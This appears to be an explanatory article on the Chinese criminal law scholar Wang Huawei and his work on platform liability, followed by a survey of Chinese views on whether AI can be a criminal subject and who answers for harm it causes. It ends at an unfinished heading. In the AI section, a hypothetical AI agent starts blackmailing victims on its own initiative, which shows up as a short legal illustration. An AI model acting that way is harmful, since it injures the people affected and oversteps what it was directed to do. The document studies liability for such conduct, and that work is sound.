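# Wang Huawei on criminal liability for platforms, algorithms and AI

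## Wang Huawei's training and the criminal law concepts behind the work

Wang Huawei (王华伟) is a Chinese scholar of criminal law who teaches at Peking University Law School. Most of Wang's writing concerns cybercrime, particularly when the state should punish a company that runs a digital service for the harm its users do. This question matters to prosecutors because the person who uploads illegal material is often hard to identify, whereas the company that carried or stored it has an office and managers. Chinese scholars have since begun to debate a related problem, criminal responsibility for harm caused by self-driving cars and other AI systems, where the person closest to the accident may be a programmer who knew nothing of it.

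Wang approaches such questions through criminal law doctrine (刑法教义学), the systematic interpretation of the criminal code on the German model. This interpretation determines the conditions of an offence and the order in which a lawyer checks them.

### Beijing and Freiburg

Wang earned a first law degree from the China Youth University of Political Studies in Beijing in 2011, according to Peking University Law School's English-language profile, *Assistant Professor Wang Huawei, Criminal Law*. Wang then earned two doctorates. The thesis for the first, from Peking University in 2017, was on the "quantitative elements" of crime, the thresholds of amount or gravity below which China treats a wrong as less than a crime. Wang wrote the second thesis at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg, finished it in 2018 and published it as Wang (2019), *Die strafrechtliche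 Verantwortlichkeit von Internet-Service-Providern* ("The criminal liability of internet service providers"). According to the author's note on Wang's book cover, the first thesis won an Outstanding Doctoral Thesis Award, and Wang, born in Hunan province in 1991, had become an editor of the journal *Criminal Law Review*.

Wang held a postdoctoral post at Peking University from July 2018 to August 2020 and joined the faculty as an assistant professor that September. Wang still held that rank in April 2022, according to the title page of Wang (2022), *已公开个人信息的刑法保护*, an article on the criminal law protection of personal information that is already public. Wang's present rank is less certain. The English profile lists Wang as an assistant professor, but its publication list stops at 2020. A conference programme from Universität Würzburg (2023) uses "Prof. Dr. Huawei Wang", a German form of address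 that does not distinguish an assistant professor from a full one.

Ulrich Sieber in Freiburg and Liang Genlin in Beijing supervised the German thesis. Sieber headed the institute's criminal law department and had written on the responsibility of internet providers since the 1990s. Liang belongs to the university's criminal law research centre. 北京大学法学院's *刑法专业方向* (2021), the law school's guide for students of criminal law, dates the centre to 1998 and names Chen Xingliang, one of the best-known criminal law scholars in China, as its head.

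Wang also translated Sieber into Chinese, and two papers came out in 2016. One, translated with a colleague, is a comparative study of the responsibility of network service providers. The other covers the problems that provider liability raises for the general rules of criminal law, which apply to every offence. Wang's own first article on the subject, Wang (2016), *网络服务提供者的刑法责任比较研究*, appeared the same year and draws heavily on Sieber. It quotes Sieber's rule that a legal assessment of a provider has to begin with what the provider can technically do, and bases its classification of providers on that rule. Wang's other translations include a history of objective imputation, the German theory of when a result counts as somebody's doing. Wang also translated a Chinese scholar's paper on awareness of wrongdoing into German.

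Wang applies this training at length in the 2019 book. After an introduction and a part on how networks function, Wang covers German law and then Chinese law under largely the same headings, and closes with a comparison. Wang's main finding is that German law tends to restrict the criminal liability of providers, while Chinese law tends to extend it. In Germany, a single statute on telemedia limited providers' liability in nearly every field of law, including criminal law. China had comparable exemptions only in civil law, and in 2015 its legislature added new offences to the criminal code that directly concern providers.

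According to Wang's publisher, the comparison gives Chinese lawyers a template for a coherent system of exemptions and shows German lawyers how a more active legislature can fight cybercrime. But the book leans towards German law, since its proposals for China mostly narrow liability with tools that German law already has. Wang does accept that the new Chinese offences help against criminals who split a crime into small jobs and never speak to one another.

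Wang names three methods in the introduction: doctrinal analysis as the basic tool, comparison, and an assessment of criminal policy. Wang included the third because the rules on providers were still changing quickly and Wang thought doctrine alone would not be enough. Doctrine still comes first, and Wang writes that it is the legal scholar's job to use theory to restrict Chinese provisions that are too broad.

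He Qingren (2025), reviewing a book on method by Chen Xingliang, defends this ambition for commentary with the German scholar Neumann's remark that a textbook on criminal law changes criminal law, whereas a textbook on ornithology does not change the birds. Scholarship changes the law only as far as judges adopt it. Wang seems aware of this limit, and also asks the Chinese legislature to settle the conflict between civil exemptions and criminal liability, even though a theoretical solution exists.

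### A driver and a faulty brake

Suppose a driver notices on Monday that the brake pedal has gone soft but keeps commuting. On Friday the brake fails at a crossing and the car kills a cyclist. Has the driver committed a crime, and has anyone else?

A lawyer trained in the German tradition splits the question of criminal liability into three stages. The first is whether the events fit the definition of an offence. The second is whether something justifies them, as when a driver without brakes steers into a parked car to spare a pedestrian. The third is whether the person is to blame, since a small child or someone in a psychosis would not be. Older Chinese textbooks use a scheme of four elements that came from Soviet law. Most of the disputes in Wang's field fall within the first stage, which has several steps of its own.

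**Conduct** comes first, and it can be an act or an omission. Driving off with a soft brake pedal is an act. An omission is criminal only if the person had a legal duty to step in, so a passer-by who spots the leaking brake fluid and walks on commits no offence. The manufacturer can have such a duty. Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, an article on the makers of defective AI products, holds that once a product is on the market, its maker is liable mainly for omissions. Huang derives the duty to act partly from the maker's better information about the danger. For an ordinary brake, that duty would mean issuing a warning and a recall. The distinction between act and omission matters for internet companies because, on the usual German reading, a host that leaves an illegal file on its server has committed an omission, and holding it liable requires identifying the source of its duty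 to act.

The **result** here is the cyclist's death, which has to be linked to the conduct. Physical causation is too broad a link, since the cyclist would also be alive if nobody had built the car. Lawyers therefore ask about *attribution* (归责), the judgement that a harmful result counts as a particular person's doing. The usual test is whether the person created a danger that the law does not permit, and whether that same danger brought about the result. The driver with the soft pedal meets both parts. If the cyclist had survived with a broken arm and died when lightning struck the hospital, the driver would still be a cause of the death, but the death would not be attributed to the driver because the danger of bad brakes did not bring it about.

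Attribution can also fail for the manufacturer. Huang lists three situations that rule out the manufacturer's criminal liability: nobody could have detected the defect with the technology of the time, some intervening factor caused the defect, or the user kept using the product despite a published warning. For example, if the manufacturer had recalled the car and the driver had thrown away the recall letter, the case against the manufacturer would be weak.

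Some danger remains even when everybody behaves well. Brakes in properly serviced cars occasionally fail, and no country bans cars for that reason. The doctrine of *permitted risk* (允许的危险) covers danger that the law accepts because the activity is useful and people take proper precautions. Chu Chencheng sets two conditions for it in *自动汽车程序设计中解决“电车难题”的刑法正当性*, an article on programming self-driving cars: the activity must bring a general surplus of benefit, and the person must have met the duty of best effort set by legislation. If both hold, there is no attribution, and the inquiry ends at the first stage. A car maker that followed every brake standard could invoke this doctrine, but our driver could not, because ignoring a soft pedal for a week is not part of what makes traffic useful.

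The next element is the state of mind. A person acts with *intent* if they know their conduct will cause harm and either want the harm or let it happen. The driver presumably hoped to arrive safely, so the charge would be *negligence* (过失), which means causing harm that one should have foreseen and could have avoided. Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, a study of accidents with self-driving cars, does not require foresight of the particular chain of events. On this view, the driver in the brake example need not have foreseen that the accident would involve a cyclist or happen on Friday. Zhou Guangquan (2026), in *人工智能时代的过失犯论*, treats the duty to avoid the result as central and foreseeability as a precondition of that duty.

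After a crash, an engineer can cut open the brake line and find a hairline crack. According to *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, an article on accidents with assisted driving, courts should use this hindsight to establish what the defect was, but should judge whether anyone could have foreseen it by what was technically knowable beforehand, because otherwise every accident would look foreseeable.

Under the *principle of reliance*, people may also rely on each other to some extent. If a garage had inspected the brakes and passed them, the driver could normally have trusted the result, and the question would be whether the mechanic was at fault. Wei uses this principle to argue that users of self-driving cars are not criminally liable, because they cannot foresee that the car will break the traffic rules.

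A driver and a manufacturer may face different charges for the same death. In the article on assisted driving, the driver's offence is causing a traffic accident (交通肇事罪), while the manufacturer can be guilty only of negligently causing death or serious injury. Chinese law does not treat two negligent parties as joint offenders, and a court judges each one separately.

Partnership requires intent. Someone who cuts a rival's brake line in order to kill is a *principal*. A friend who lends the cutters, knowing the plan, is an *accomplice*, whose liability depends on the principal's crime. The friend might also help in secret, say by leaving the cutters where the killer will find them. Wang points out that German law allows for such hidden assistance, whereas Article 25 of the Chinese code requires shared intent. Shared intent is hard to prove online, where a host and a criminal user have usually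 never communicated, and this is one reason the Chinese legislature made certain kinds of help separate offences. The hardware shop that sold the cutters raises the problem of *neutral assistance* (中立帮助行为), an ordinary business act that in fact helps someone else commit a crime.

One of the two cases that open Wang's book depended on these same steps. The manager of CompuServe's German subsidiary gave customers access to data stored by the American parent company, some of which was illegal pornography. A Munich court convicted the manager in 1998, but the court of appeal acquitted in 1999. It held that the manager was not a joint principal, because the subsidiary was wholly subordinate to its parent. It also held that the manager was not an accomplice, because the failure to block the material had not caused its distribution and there was no duty to act. The court found no intent either.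 In the other case, the managers of the Chinese video company Kuaibo were convicted, and the appeal court upheld the convictions.

### What an offence protects, and when to leave it alone

Every offence exists to protect some good, such as life, property or data security. Chinese scholars call this good the *legal interest* (法益). In *我国数据犯罪的司法困境与出路*, an article on data crime, Yang Zhiqiong writes that the concept guides the interpretation of an offence and distinguishes one offence from another.

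China's separate offence of sabotaging vehicles illustrates both points. It protects public safety and applies even if nobody gets hurt. Cutting a brake line is a clear case. Scratching the paint also damages a vehicle, but it endangers no one on the road, so a judge who considers the legal interest will not count it as sabotage. It is at most an offence against property, which has its own conditions. The scope of an offence therefore depends largely on which legal interest it is taken to protect. When scholars disagree about that interest, as they do for personal information, they also disagree about who has committed a crime.

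Violating a legal interest is not enough to justify punishment. Wei calls criminal law the last and most important line of defence for legal interests, and most scholars in this tradition would at least agree that it is the last. Prison and a criminal record are the harshest things a state does to people in peacetime, so it should use other means first where they are enough. If the soft brake had led only to a dented door, for example, it would be enough for the driver to pay for the repair.

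Liu Hao (2023), in *侵犯公民个人信息罪的法益构造及其规范解释*, turns this idea into a sequence of tests for the misuse of personal information. The conduct must first be a civil wrong. Only then may a court consider whether it is a crime, which Liu argues also requires a danger to someone's person or property. More generally, Article 13 of the Chinese criminal code provides that a plainly minor act that does little harm is not a crime. Wang studied that clause early on, in a 2015 article that drew on 120 judgments.

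The weak point of the last-resort principle is its assumption that milder means work. If a driver damages a door, the owner can trace the driver by the licence plate and sue. But internet users are spread across the world and hard to pursue, so legislators find it more practical to regulate the providers, as Wang concedes. Wang worries that requiring a company to inspect everything its users send burdens it disproportionately and harms both technical innovation and the free flow of information.

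### Wang's subjects by date

The titles below come from Peking University Law School's list up to 2020 and from separate publications after that. Wang kept writing about accomplice liability after turning to platforms, and some of the most direct work on it dates from 2019 and 2020.

- 2013–2015: joint crime in international criminal law; the Chinese system of complicity; the filter in Article 13.
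- 2016–2017: the comparative article on service providers; the two Sieber translations; a commentary on the Kuaibo case.
- 2019: the German monograph; an article on safe harbour rules, which free a provider from liability for users' content under set conditions; a critique of treating online helpers as principals.
- 2020: articles on neutral assistance and on the liability of online platforms in Germany.
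- 2022: the article on personal information that is already public.
- 2023: a talk at Universität Würzburg on the regulation of platform crime.

None of these titles is about AI systems.

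## When an online platform is criminally liable for what its users do

Chinese statutes place duties on "network service providers" (网络服务提供者), a term that covers companies that connect homes to the internet, rent out server space or write news. In the 2016 article, Wang argues that no single rule of liability can fit all of them. Chinese scholars had been debating how far providers should be liable for their users' crimes without saying which providers they meant, and Wang sees this as a major reason why the limits of liability were unclear.

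### Four types of provider

German and EU law classify providers by their technical function. Germany began doing this in a 1997 statute, and the EU refined the classification in its 2000 directive on electronic commerce. Germany's Telemedia Act of 2007 then set out the four types that Wang recommends.

| Type | Role in the example | When it escapes liability |
|---|---|---|
| Content provider | Publishes a video of its own | No special exemption |
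| Access provider | Carries the data to and from the forum | If it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or alter the data |
| Caching provider | Keeps an automatic, temporary copy so that the next viewer gets the video faster | If it leaves the data unaltered, follows the usual technical rules, and deletes the copy promptly on learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
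| Storage provider (host) | Stores the video for the user | If it does not know of the illegal content, or removes it promptly on finding out |

A German access provider loses its exemption if it deliberately works with the user to break the law, and a host loses its exemption if the user acts under the host's authority or control. Wang, citing a German textbook, says the principle behind the scheme is that the closer a provider is to the content, the earlier it becomes liable.

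Access, caching and storage providers have no general *duty to monitor* (监控义务), an obligation to look for illegal content they haven't been told about. Wang gives several reasons, many of them from Sieber. Freedom of information is a constitutional value. A company that carries data cannot inspect it in real time, because the volume is too great and much of it is encrypted. An effective filter would require banning encryption and surveilling everyone. Wang adds that heavy duties would set providers against their users and the state, when all three need to cooperate to fight cybercrime.

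The technical argument is a much stronger defense for access providers than for hosts. Sieber himself wrote that control is feasible mainly at the two ends of a transmission, and a host is at one of them. For hosts, the case against monitoring therefore rests mostly on cost and free speech.

China had already tried to classify providers in a 2005 regulation of the Ministry of Public Security, which distinguished access services, data centres, information services and "internet surfing services", meaning internet cafés. Wang objects that these categories are business models and that they overlap. A data centre may offer access, caching and storage at once, and an internet café is a customer of an access provider. Providers' duties were also broad and active. A 2000 regulation required information services to guarantee that their content was lawful, and in a 2012 decision the legislature told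 providers to strengthen their management of what users post.

Wang thinks that legal scholars can introduce the four types without waiting for new legislation, because the Chinese provisions are general enough to accommodate them. That seems right for the types themselves, since a judge can easily ask what a company did on a technical level. The exemptions are harder to adopt, because in Germany they are written into statute and the Chinese rules on monitoring take the opposite approach.

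Wang's list of four types also lacks a separate category for search engines and links, which American copyright law and the Chinese regulation modelled on it both have. But Wang has a good reason for refusing to add "platform" as a type. A platform may carry, store or publish content, so a court has to classify each of a company's services separately.

### Safe harbour in a criminal court

Lawyers call such exemptions *safe harbour* rules (避风港原则). China has them only in civil law, including copyright rules from 2006, so a host could be safe from a lawsuit over a pirated film and still be prosecuted over it. In the 2019 article on safe harbour, Wang calls this a structural imbalance and argues that it conflicts with the unity of the legal order, the principle that branches of law should not contradict each other. Wang compares China with the United States and Germany and concludes that safe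 harbour should bind criminal courts as well.

The safe harbour rules would apply in two steps. A court would first ask whether the provider meets the conditions of safe harbour, and would begin the criminal assessment only if the provider does not. In that assessment, the same rules would limit both the objective side of the offence (what the provider had a duty to do) and the mental side (what it knew). For example, a host that ignored a notice about one video would lose its safe harbour for that video, but these limits could still prevent a court from blaming it for every other illegal file on its servers.

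German lawyers treat these two steps as competing models. In the "filter" model, courts apply the exemptions before the criminal code, while in the "integration" model they use the exemptions to interpret the elements of each offence. Critics of the filter say that courts would examine some elements twice and have difficulty with accomplices and mistakes of fact. In 2016 Wang saw little practical difference between the models, and by 2019 was using both in sequence. The objection about double examination also applies to that combination, because the host's knowledge matters at both steps.

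Wang Huawei's argument depends mainly on the premise that what civil law permits cannot be a crime. This premise has some force, because if criminal law is the last resort, prison looks out of place where the victim cannot even claim damages. Wang Lin (2016), in *网络犯罪参与行为刑事责任模式的教义学塑造*, likewise sees no reason for criminal law to demand more of providers than tort law does.

But exempting a host from damages is not quite the same as permitting what it does. As Wang Lin explains, American copyright law exempts hosts because it leaves copyright owners to search for illegal copies. Pornography has no equivalent owner to search for it, and usually nobody who would sue, so this reason does not apply.

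A bigger problem is that Chinese law is itself not unified. In *公法阴影下的避风港*, Yao Zhiwei describes a paradox in which private law frees providers from reviewing content while public law requires them to review it. Courts then treat a breach of the public duty as fault in private lawsuits, which undermines the safe harbour even within private law. Yao proposes a "firewall" between the two kinds of duty and an exemption for providers that have fulfilled their public duty of review.

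A prosecutor could therefore also appeal to the unity of the legal order and argue that criminal law should follow administrative law. Wang needs a further reason for giving civil law priority. The arguments about free information and excessive burdens can supply one, but then Wang's conclusion depends mostly on them rather than on the unity of the legal order. The German comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because in Germany the legislature extended the exemptions to criminal law.

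### The two offences of 2015

The Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Code added two relevant offences. **Article 286-1**, refusing to perform network security duties (拒不履行信息网络安全管理义务罪), applies to a provider that neglects its duties under laws and administrative regulations and refuses a regulator's order to correct this. The refusal must also lead to the wide spread of illegal information, a leak of user data with serious consequences, or a loss of criminal evidence that seriously obstructs a prosecution, or involve other serious circumstances. The maximum sentence is three years.

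Wang objects that this offence lists four kinds of outcome but no kinds of provider, so the same rule applies to a cable company and a video host. The requirement of a regulator's order greatly reduces this problem. A host that deletes a video when the regulator orders it to cannot commit the offence, much as a host that deletes one after a notice keeps its safe harbour. The offence conflicts with the safe harbour when the regulator orders something more general, such as better monitoring, because a provider in a safe harbour has no duty to monitor.

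Other scholars try to narrow the offence without classifying providers by type. Shi Lingshan (2024), in *积极义务、犯罪化与信息网络犯罪治理*, accepts that imposing active duties on providers is rational, but denies that breaching one automatically deserves punishment. Shi wants criminal law to keep such duties to a minimum. Li Bencan (2025), in *网络暴力犯罪处罚范围的教义学建构*, an article on online abuse, would hold platforms liable for omissions only where action is necessary and possible and can reasonably be expected of them. Li's test would probably exempt most access providers from liability, as Wang also wants.

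**Article 287-2**, aiding network crime (帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪), applies to anyone who knows that others are using the internet to commit crimes and helps them with internet access, server hosting, storage, transmission, advertising or payments, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is again three years. Wang objects that the article sets the same conditions and punishment for these different services, which may be disproportionate.

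Prosecutors now use this offence often. Yu Gaizhi and Chen Bowen (2025), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服*, count it among the three offences whose use has kept rising in recent years. They find that courts are unclear about what "knowing" means and inconsistent about how the offence relates to ordinary complicity. Jing Lijia (2025), in *论帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的规范属性*, studied 1,796 judgments from 2021 to 2023 in one city in central China. Jing says many scholars worry that the offence has become a catch-all, and that the debate has moved on to whether it should exist at all.

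Article 287-2 avoids the requirement of shared intent by making help a separate crime. Chinese scholars call this treating aiders as principals (共犯正犯化). Its supporters point out that online help can do more damage than the crime it assists. For example, a person who uploads one pornographic video does limited harm, but the platform may show it to an enormous audience.

Wang Lin made a detailed case against this technique three years before Wang Huawei's 2019 critique. In German and Japanese law, a helper normally gets a lighter sentence than a principal, so courts have a motive to relabel an important helper as a principal. A Chinese court decides separately what part somebody played and how important it was. It can call a platform a helper and still sentence it as a main culprit, so the problem the new offence was meant to solve does not exist in China.

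Wang Lin also finds that making help a separate crime has side effects, because helping the helper becomes punishable too. Under a 2010 judicial interpretation, a provider that serves at least five pornographic websites counts as a principal, which leaves courts unsure how to treat a provider that serves four. The two new offences also overlap. If an authority tells a storage company about obscene files and the company carries on, the notice can prove knowledge under Article 287-2, while the refusal to act fulfils Article 286-1.

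But going back to ordinary complicity would not necessarily mean fewer convictions. Wang Lin would treat a provider as an accomplice once it has ignored a notice, even one from a user, and would presume that it knows about whatever appears on its trending lists. *双层区分制对网络犯罪帮助行为认定的纠偏与重构* (2024) takes the same approach and recommends using Article 287-2 as little as possible.

In *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化*, Deng Jinting keeps the offence but sorts the help by how much it contributes to the crime. Article 287-2 would cover help before or after the criminal act, and prosecutors would have to prove both the helper's knowledge and the unlawfulness of what others did. Deng's scheme covers advertisers and payment companies, which Article 287-2 names but which do not fit any of Wang's four types.

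### Ordinary business that helps a criminal

Many of the Chinese scholars who wanted to protect providers argued that they gave only neutral assistance, like a hardware shop that sells bolt cutters to a future killer. In 2016 Wang accepted this argument for access providers only. Caching and storage providers control the space where the content sits, so once they know about it they have a duty to delete or block it, and failing to do so is not neutral.

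Wang (2020), in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Neutral Help Behavior*, argues that neutrality and ordinariness have no independent meaning, and that in cases of neutral help the common feature is that somebody helped in the course of a job. Because this describes the helper, it is not a reliable reason for an acquittal. Wang therefore gives up the search for a single justification and considers four factors: whether the helper created a risk, how closely the help was connected to the crime in time and place, what the norms of the industry require, and whether one could expect the helper to act differently.

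The shop example shows how these might work. Selling cutters ordinarily creates hardly any risk, but selling them to a man who is shouting threats at somebody outside the door creates a great deal. The crime is then minutes away, and the seller could easily refuse. For an online host, industry norms would probably matter more, such as whether similar companies respond to complaints within a day.

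This flexibility makes liability harder to predict. Wang does not rank the four factors in the abstract, so a company that wants to know in advance whether its service is legal would get less help from them than from the four provider types. Wang had complained about vague limits in 2016.

In *中立的帮助行为与客观归责理论*, Yao Wanqin (2017) applies only the usual test for attribution, which requires that the helper created an unpermitted danger and that this danger was then realised. Wang's factors could help decide whether a danger is permitted, so the two approaches may often lead to the same verdict.

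Ouyang Benqi takes a stricter view. In *论网络环境下著作权侵权的刑事归责* (2018), Ouyang argues that a provider that knowingly gives technical services to someone committing criminal copyright infringement is an accomplice and cannot plead neutral assistance. This is close to Wang's position on hosts but not on access providers, because Ouyang makes knowledge decisive, while Wang looks first at technical function. Under Ouyang's rule, a cable company that learns from a newspaper that one of its customers runs a piracy site would face a real risk of criminal liability.

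Wang bases the duty to delete on the provider's technical control over its storage, whereas Ouyang bases it on the provider's own earlier conduct, which created a danger. Wang's basis seems safer because running an ordinary hosting service is useful. If the dangers of doing so are permitted, it is hard to see why it should create a special duty.

### The Kuaibo case

Kuaibo, a company in Shenzhen, distributed a free video player that many people used to watch pornography. In *论P2P共享服务提供者的刑事责任*, Gao Lei (2017) uses the judgments to reconstruct how Kuaibo's two-part system worked.

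The first was peer-to-peer sharing, in which users' computers send files directly to each other. A website owner ran Kuaibo's software on a video to generate a code, and put a link containing the code on a site. Kuaibo's tracking server recorded the owner's internet address. When a viewer clicked the link, the server matched the code to computers that had the file, and the viewer downloaded it from them. Kuaibo did not store the video when it was shared this way.

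The second part was a network of more than 1,000 cache servers around the country. Once viewers had requested a video often enough, for example 20 times in seven days, a server fetched a copy and kept it. When somebody wanted to watch a video, the system checked the cache servers first because peer-to-peer downloads were usually slower.

Both courts convicted the company and its managers of disseminating obscene material for profit. The trial court relied mainly on omission, reasoning that the company had a legal duty to prevent the spread of pornography, could have used automatic or human review, and knowingly let the spread continue. It also held that storing the videos in the cache and supplying them from there was itself distribution. The appeal court found both an act and an omission, and stressed that the company had neglected its duties even after several administrative penalties.

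Applying the four types in Wang's 2016 article to Kuaibo gives a mixed result. Its player and tracking server come closest to an access service, although a server that matches requests to files resembles a search engine, which is not on Wang's list. Under this classification, Kuaibo has a fairly good defence for the player and tracking server.

The cache servers are harder to classify. If they count as caching under the EU directive, the exemption from liability ends when the company learns that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal, and a general penalty for poor supervision might not be enough to end it. If they count as storage, the exemption ends when the company learns of the illegal content. But the storage exemption covers material stored at a user's request, and Kuaibo's own system chose what to copy. Wang's 2016 rule requires both caching and storage providers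 to act once they know of illegal content, so under that rule a conviction for this part of the case looks defensible.

Liability still depends on what "know" means. Gao points out that the courts found that Kuaibo knew its system contained large amounts of obscene video, but did not ask whether it knew of particular files. In the American case against the music service Napster, the court required knowledge of specific infringing material. A criminal court that took safe harbour seriously, as Wang wants, would probably have had to look more closely at which kind of knowledge was required.

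Gao criticises both judgments for failing to distinguish the cache from the sharing service. The courts also failed to examine how much control the tracking server gave the company. A Taiwanese court did better in a case about the music service Kuro, identifying four points, from the user's search to the final transfer, at which the operator could have filtered a file.

For the sharing service, Gao proposes a test drawn from American copyright cases: how the lawful uses compare with the unlawful ones, whether the company encouraged the unlawful ones, and what it would have cost to stop them. Even a company that fails this test has only *secondary liability* (次生责任), responsibility for somebody else's wrong. Gao justifies this liability on policy grounds: prosecuting one company is cheaper than prosecuting thousands of anonymous users, the company is better able to bear the responsibility,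 and it controls the channel. Gao uses these grounds only to restrict punishment, so where the direct offenders are few and easy to find, the state should prosecute them and not the company.

Gao applies this to the owners of chat groups on WeChat. In one case, a court convicted an owner who had let others post 451 obscene videos in a group with 57 members. Gao would normally acquit such an owner, because the police could easily identify the people who posted.

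This test handles peer-to-peer services better than Wang's types do, because it is based on the uses and design of a particular technology. Its weakness is that a company's guilt depends on how easily the police can catch other people. If two companies ran identical services but one had anonymous users, only that company would be guilty. Wang's scheme would treat both companies the same way.

### The draft law of 2026

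In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law (网络犯罪防治法) for public comment. The draft left the effective date blank, and its progress since then is unclear.

The draft sorts providers by service in much more detail than Wang proposed. It has separate provisions for internet access, telecoms, domain names, hosting and content delivery, and lists ten more services, including search, payments, advertising, app stores, games and generative AI. Article 5 also requires each provider's duties to match its type of service, size and capabilities.

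The draft uses the type of service to determine what a provider has to look for, whereas German law uses it to determine when a provider is exempt. Access providers would have to find and block websites and apps that violate state rules. Hosts and cloud companies would have to detect illegal information, malicious code and unlawful virtual private networks. All network operators would have to report signs of crime to the police and give the police and state security agencies technical interfaces and help with decryption. This is close to the general duty to monitor that Wang argued against, and it would cover access providers, the group Wang most wanted to protect.

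A provider that breached these duties would face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, and could lose its licence. Managers could face personal fines of up to 200,000 yuan. The draft creates no new crimes and refers to existing criminal law for serious violations. It could still widen criminal liability considerably, because Article 286-1 of the criminal code punishes providers that refuse to correct a breach of their duties under "laws and administrative regulations", and the draft would add dozens of such duties.

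## Whether an AI system can be an offender, and who answers for the harm it causes

In the platform cases, somebody other than the company had committed a crime, even if the police could not find that person. A self-driving car or a learning robot can injure people without anyone having committed a crime. Chinese scholars therefore ask whether the machine itself could be guilty, and which of the people behind it should answer for the injury. These questions are separate, because a guilty machine would not automatically clear its maker. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge 2024), an overview of the field, also treats them separately.

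Wang has no documented answer to either question. Peking University Law School lists cybercrime and "information criminal law" among Wang's research interests, and both could extend to AI, but there is no known article by Wang on robots, self-driving cars or generative AI. One may exist, because the public record of Wang's work is incomplete after 2020. Its position can't be inferred from the views of Wang's colleagues.

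### Could a machine commit a crime?

A *criminal subject* (刑事责任主体) is an entity that can itself commit a crime and bear the punishment. Chinese law recognises natural persons and organisations, so the legislature has already extended criminal liability beyond human beings once. But a company acts through its staff and a fine costs its owners money, whereas a robot is not made up of people who would feel a fine.

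Liu Xianquan, a professor at the East China University of Political Science and Law, goes further and argues that a strong AI could itself be guilty if it acted independently, outside the program its designers wrote. For weak AI, Liu holds people responsible. *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, the Japanese translation of Liu's article on criminal responsibility in the age of AI, places ordinary robots in the past, weak AI in the present and strong AI in the future.

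*生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成*, an article on generative AI and criminal capacity, applies this thinking to ChatGPT. It still classes ChatGPT as weak AI, but argues that a system's lack of humanity, life or a brain does not rule out criminal responsibility, and neither does the lack of a suitable punishment in the current criminal code. It then suggests that generative AI may be subject to moral law as well as the laws of nature, as humans are, and presumes on that basis that generative AI might have free will. This last step is weak, because rebutting four objections to a machine's guilt is not evidence that any particular machine has free will.

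In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?"), Ye Liangfang rejects the idea that AI can be criminally responsible. Ye argues that AI does well in single fields but cannot cross between them, that it can neither develop consciousness nor receive it from outside, and that without emotions it cannot enjoy a crime or suffer a punishment. The first argument is weaker now that a single language model can write software, translate novels and prove theorems. The second is a prediction about technology, on which lawyers have no special authority. The point about punishment seems the most useful to a court. Erasing a program would stop it from doing more harm, and repairing it might too, but neither requires a conviction.

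German lawyers disagree about whether free will matters here. Eric Hilgendorf points out that courts convict people on the basis of intent, awareness of wrongdoing and the absence of an excuse, without examining free will. Because the state merely assumes that humans are free, he sees no barrier to extending the concepts of action and guilt to machines. Jan Joerden replies that guilt and human dignity mean nothing without freedom, and that a robot's freedom is incompatible with human freedom. If Hilgendorf is right, Ye's argument about free will is much weaker, but the objection that punishing a machine is pointless still stands.

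Some scholars think the debate is mostly a waste of effort. *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (Liu Yanhong, 2019) attacks what Liu calls anti-intellectual AI research in law. Liu describes a surge in publications from 2017, when the government issued its national AI plan, and complains that many combine "AI" and "law" at random, invent false problems and abandon doctrine. In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, an article on corporate compliance and AI, Yu Chong writes of "science-fiction criminal law" and wants courts to judge the developer's conduct instead of the machine's.

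This complaint is fair as a matter of priorities, since no court currently has to try a strong AI. But a machine's autonomy also affects whether anyone else is guilty. According to Wei, Liu Yanhong argued in 2022 that holding designers responsible for an AI's decisions is plainly wrong, because those decisions result from the system's autonomy and designers cannot control them. If neither the machine nor its designer can be guilty, there may be nobody left to prosecute.

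In *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, Wu Yisen (2025) tries to give a machine's autonomy a legal role without punishing the machine. Wu separates the ability to act legally from the capacity for guilt, so an AI system could count as an "acting subject" (行为主体) and take part in a crime, while only people would answer for it. Suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent to collect money from victims, and the agent starts blackmailing them on its own initiative. Criminal law already has rules for a partner who goes beyond the common plan, and under Wu's theory a court could use them to decide how much of the blackmail to attribute to the fraudster.

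Wu objects to treating AI as a criminal subject mainly because nobody can say when the theory should begin to apply. But Wu's own theory covers only systems that have autonomous consciousness when they act and whose behaviour is socially equivalent to a human's. A court would find it at least as hard to establish consciousness in an AI agent as to recognise a strong AI.

### A robot that learns after its sale

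Suppose a shopping centre buys a robot that carries meals from the restaurants to customers' tables and adjusts its routes with experience. After three months it has learned that people standing still rarely move, and that passing close behind them saves time. A woman then steps back from a shop window, the robot hits her, and she breaks her hip.

Nobody programmed that manoeuvre, and the robot did not malfunction. If the injury is severe enough, the charge would be negligently causing serious injury (过失致人重伤罪). The possible defendants are the designer of the learning software, the manufacturer, the shopping centre and the waiter who sent the robot off with a bowl of noodles.

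Wei argues that the user of a fully self-driving car is a cause of its accidents, though some Chinese scholars disagree because the car does all the driving. In Wei's view, the program controls the braking but the user decides where and when the car travels, so the two produce the collision together. By the same reasoning, the waiter is a cause of the broken hip. The principle of reliance would still protect the waiter, who could trust the manufacturer's assurance that the robot was safe around people.

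Wei makes exceptions for a user who knows that the car may break the traffic rules, switches on the system in fog despite a warning, or ignores a repair alert. If the waiter had seen the robot clip two customers that week, the defence would be much weaker. These exceptions would probably apply to the shopping centre more often than to the waiter, because the centre receives all the complaints.

In *容许风险与自动驾驶场景中的注意义务*, an article on permitted risk and self-driving cars, Li Yu (2024) proposes that criminal law allocate the risk among developers, manufacturers, sellers, users and other people on the road. Li wants the allocation to be fair and efficient, society to share some of the risk, and the duties of care to take account of time. Time matters for a robot that learns, because its designer knows most about it on the day of delivery, but after three months in one building the operator may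 know more about how it behaves there.

### What the designer had to foresee

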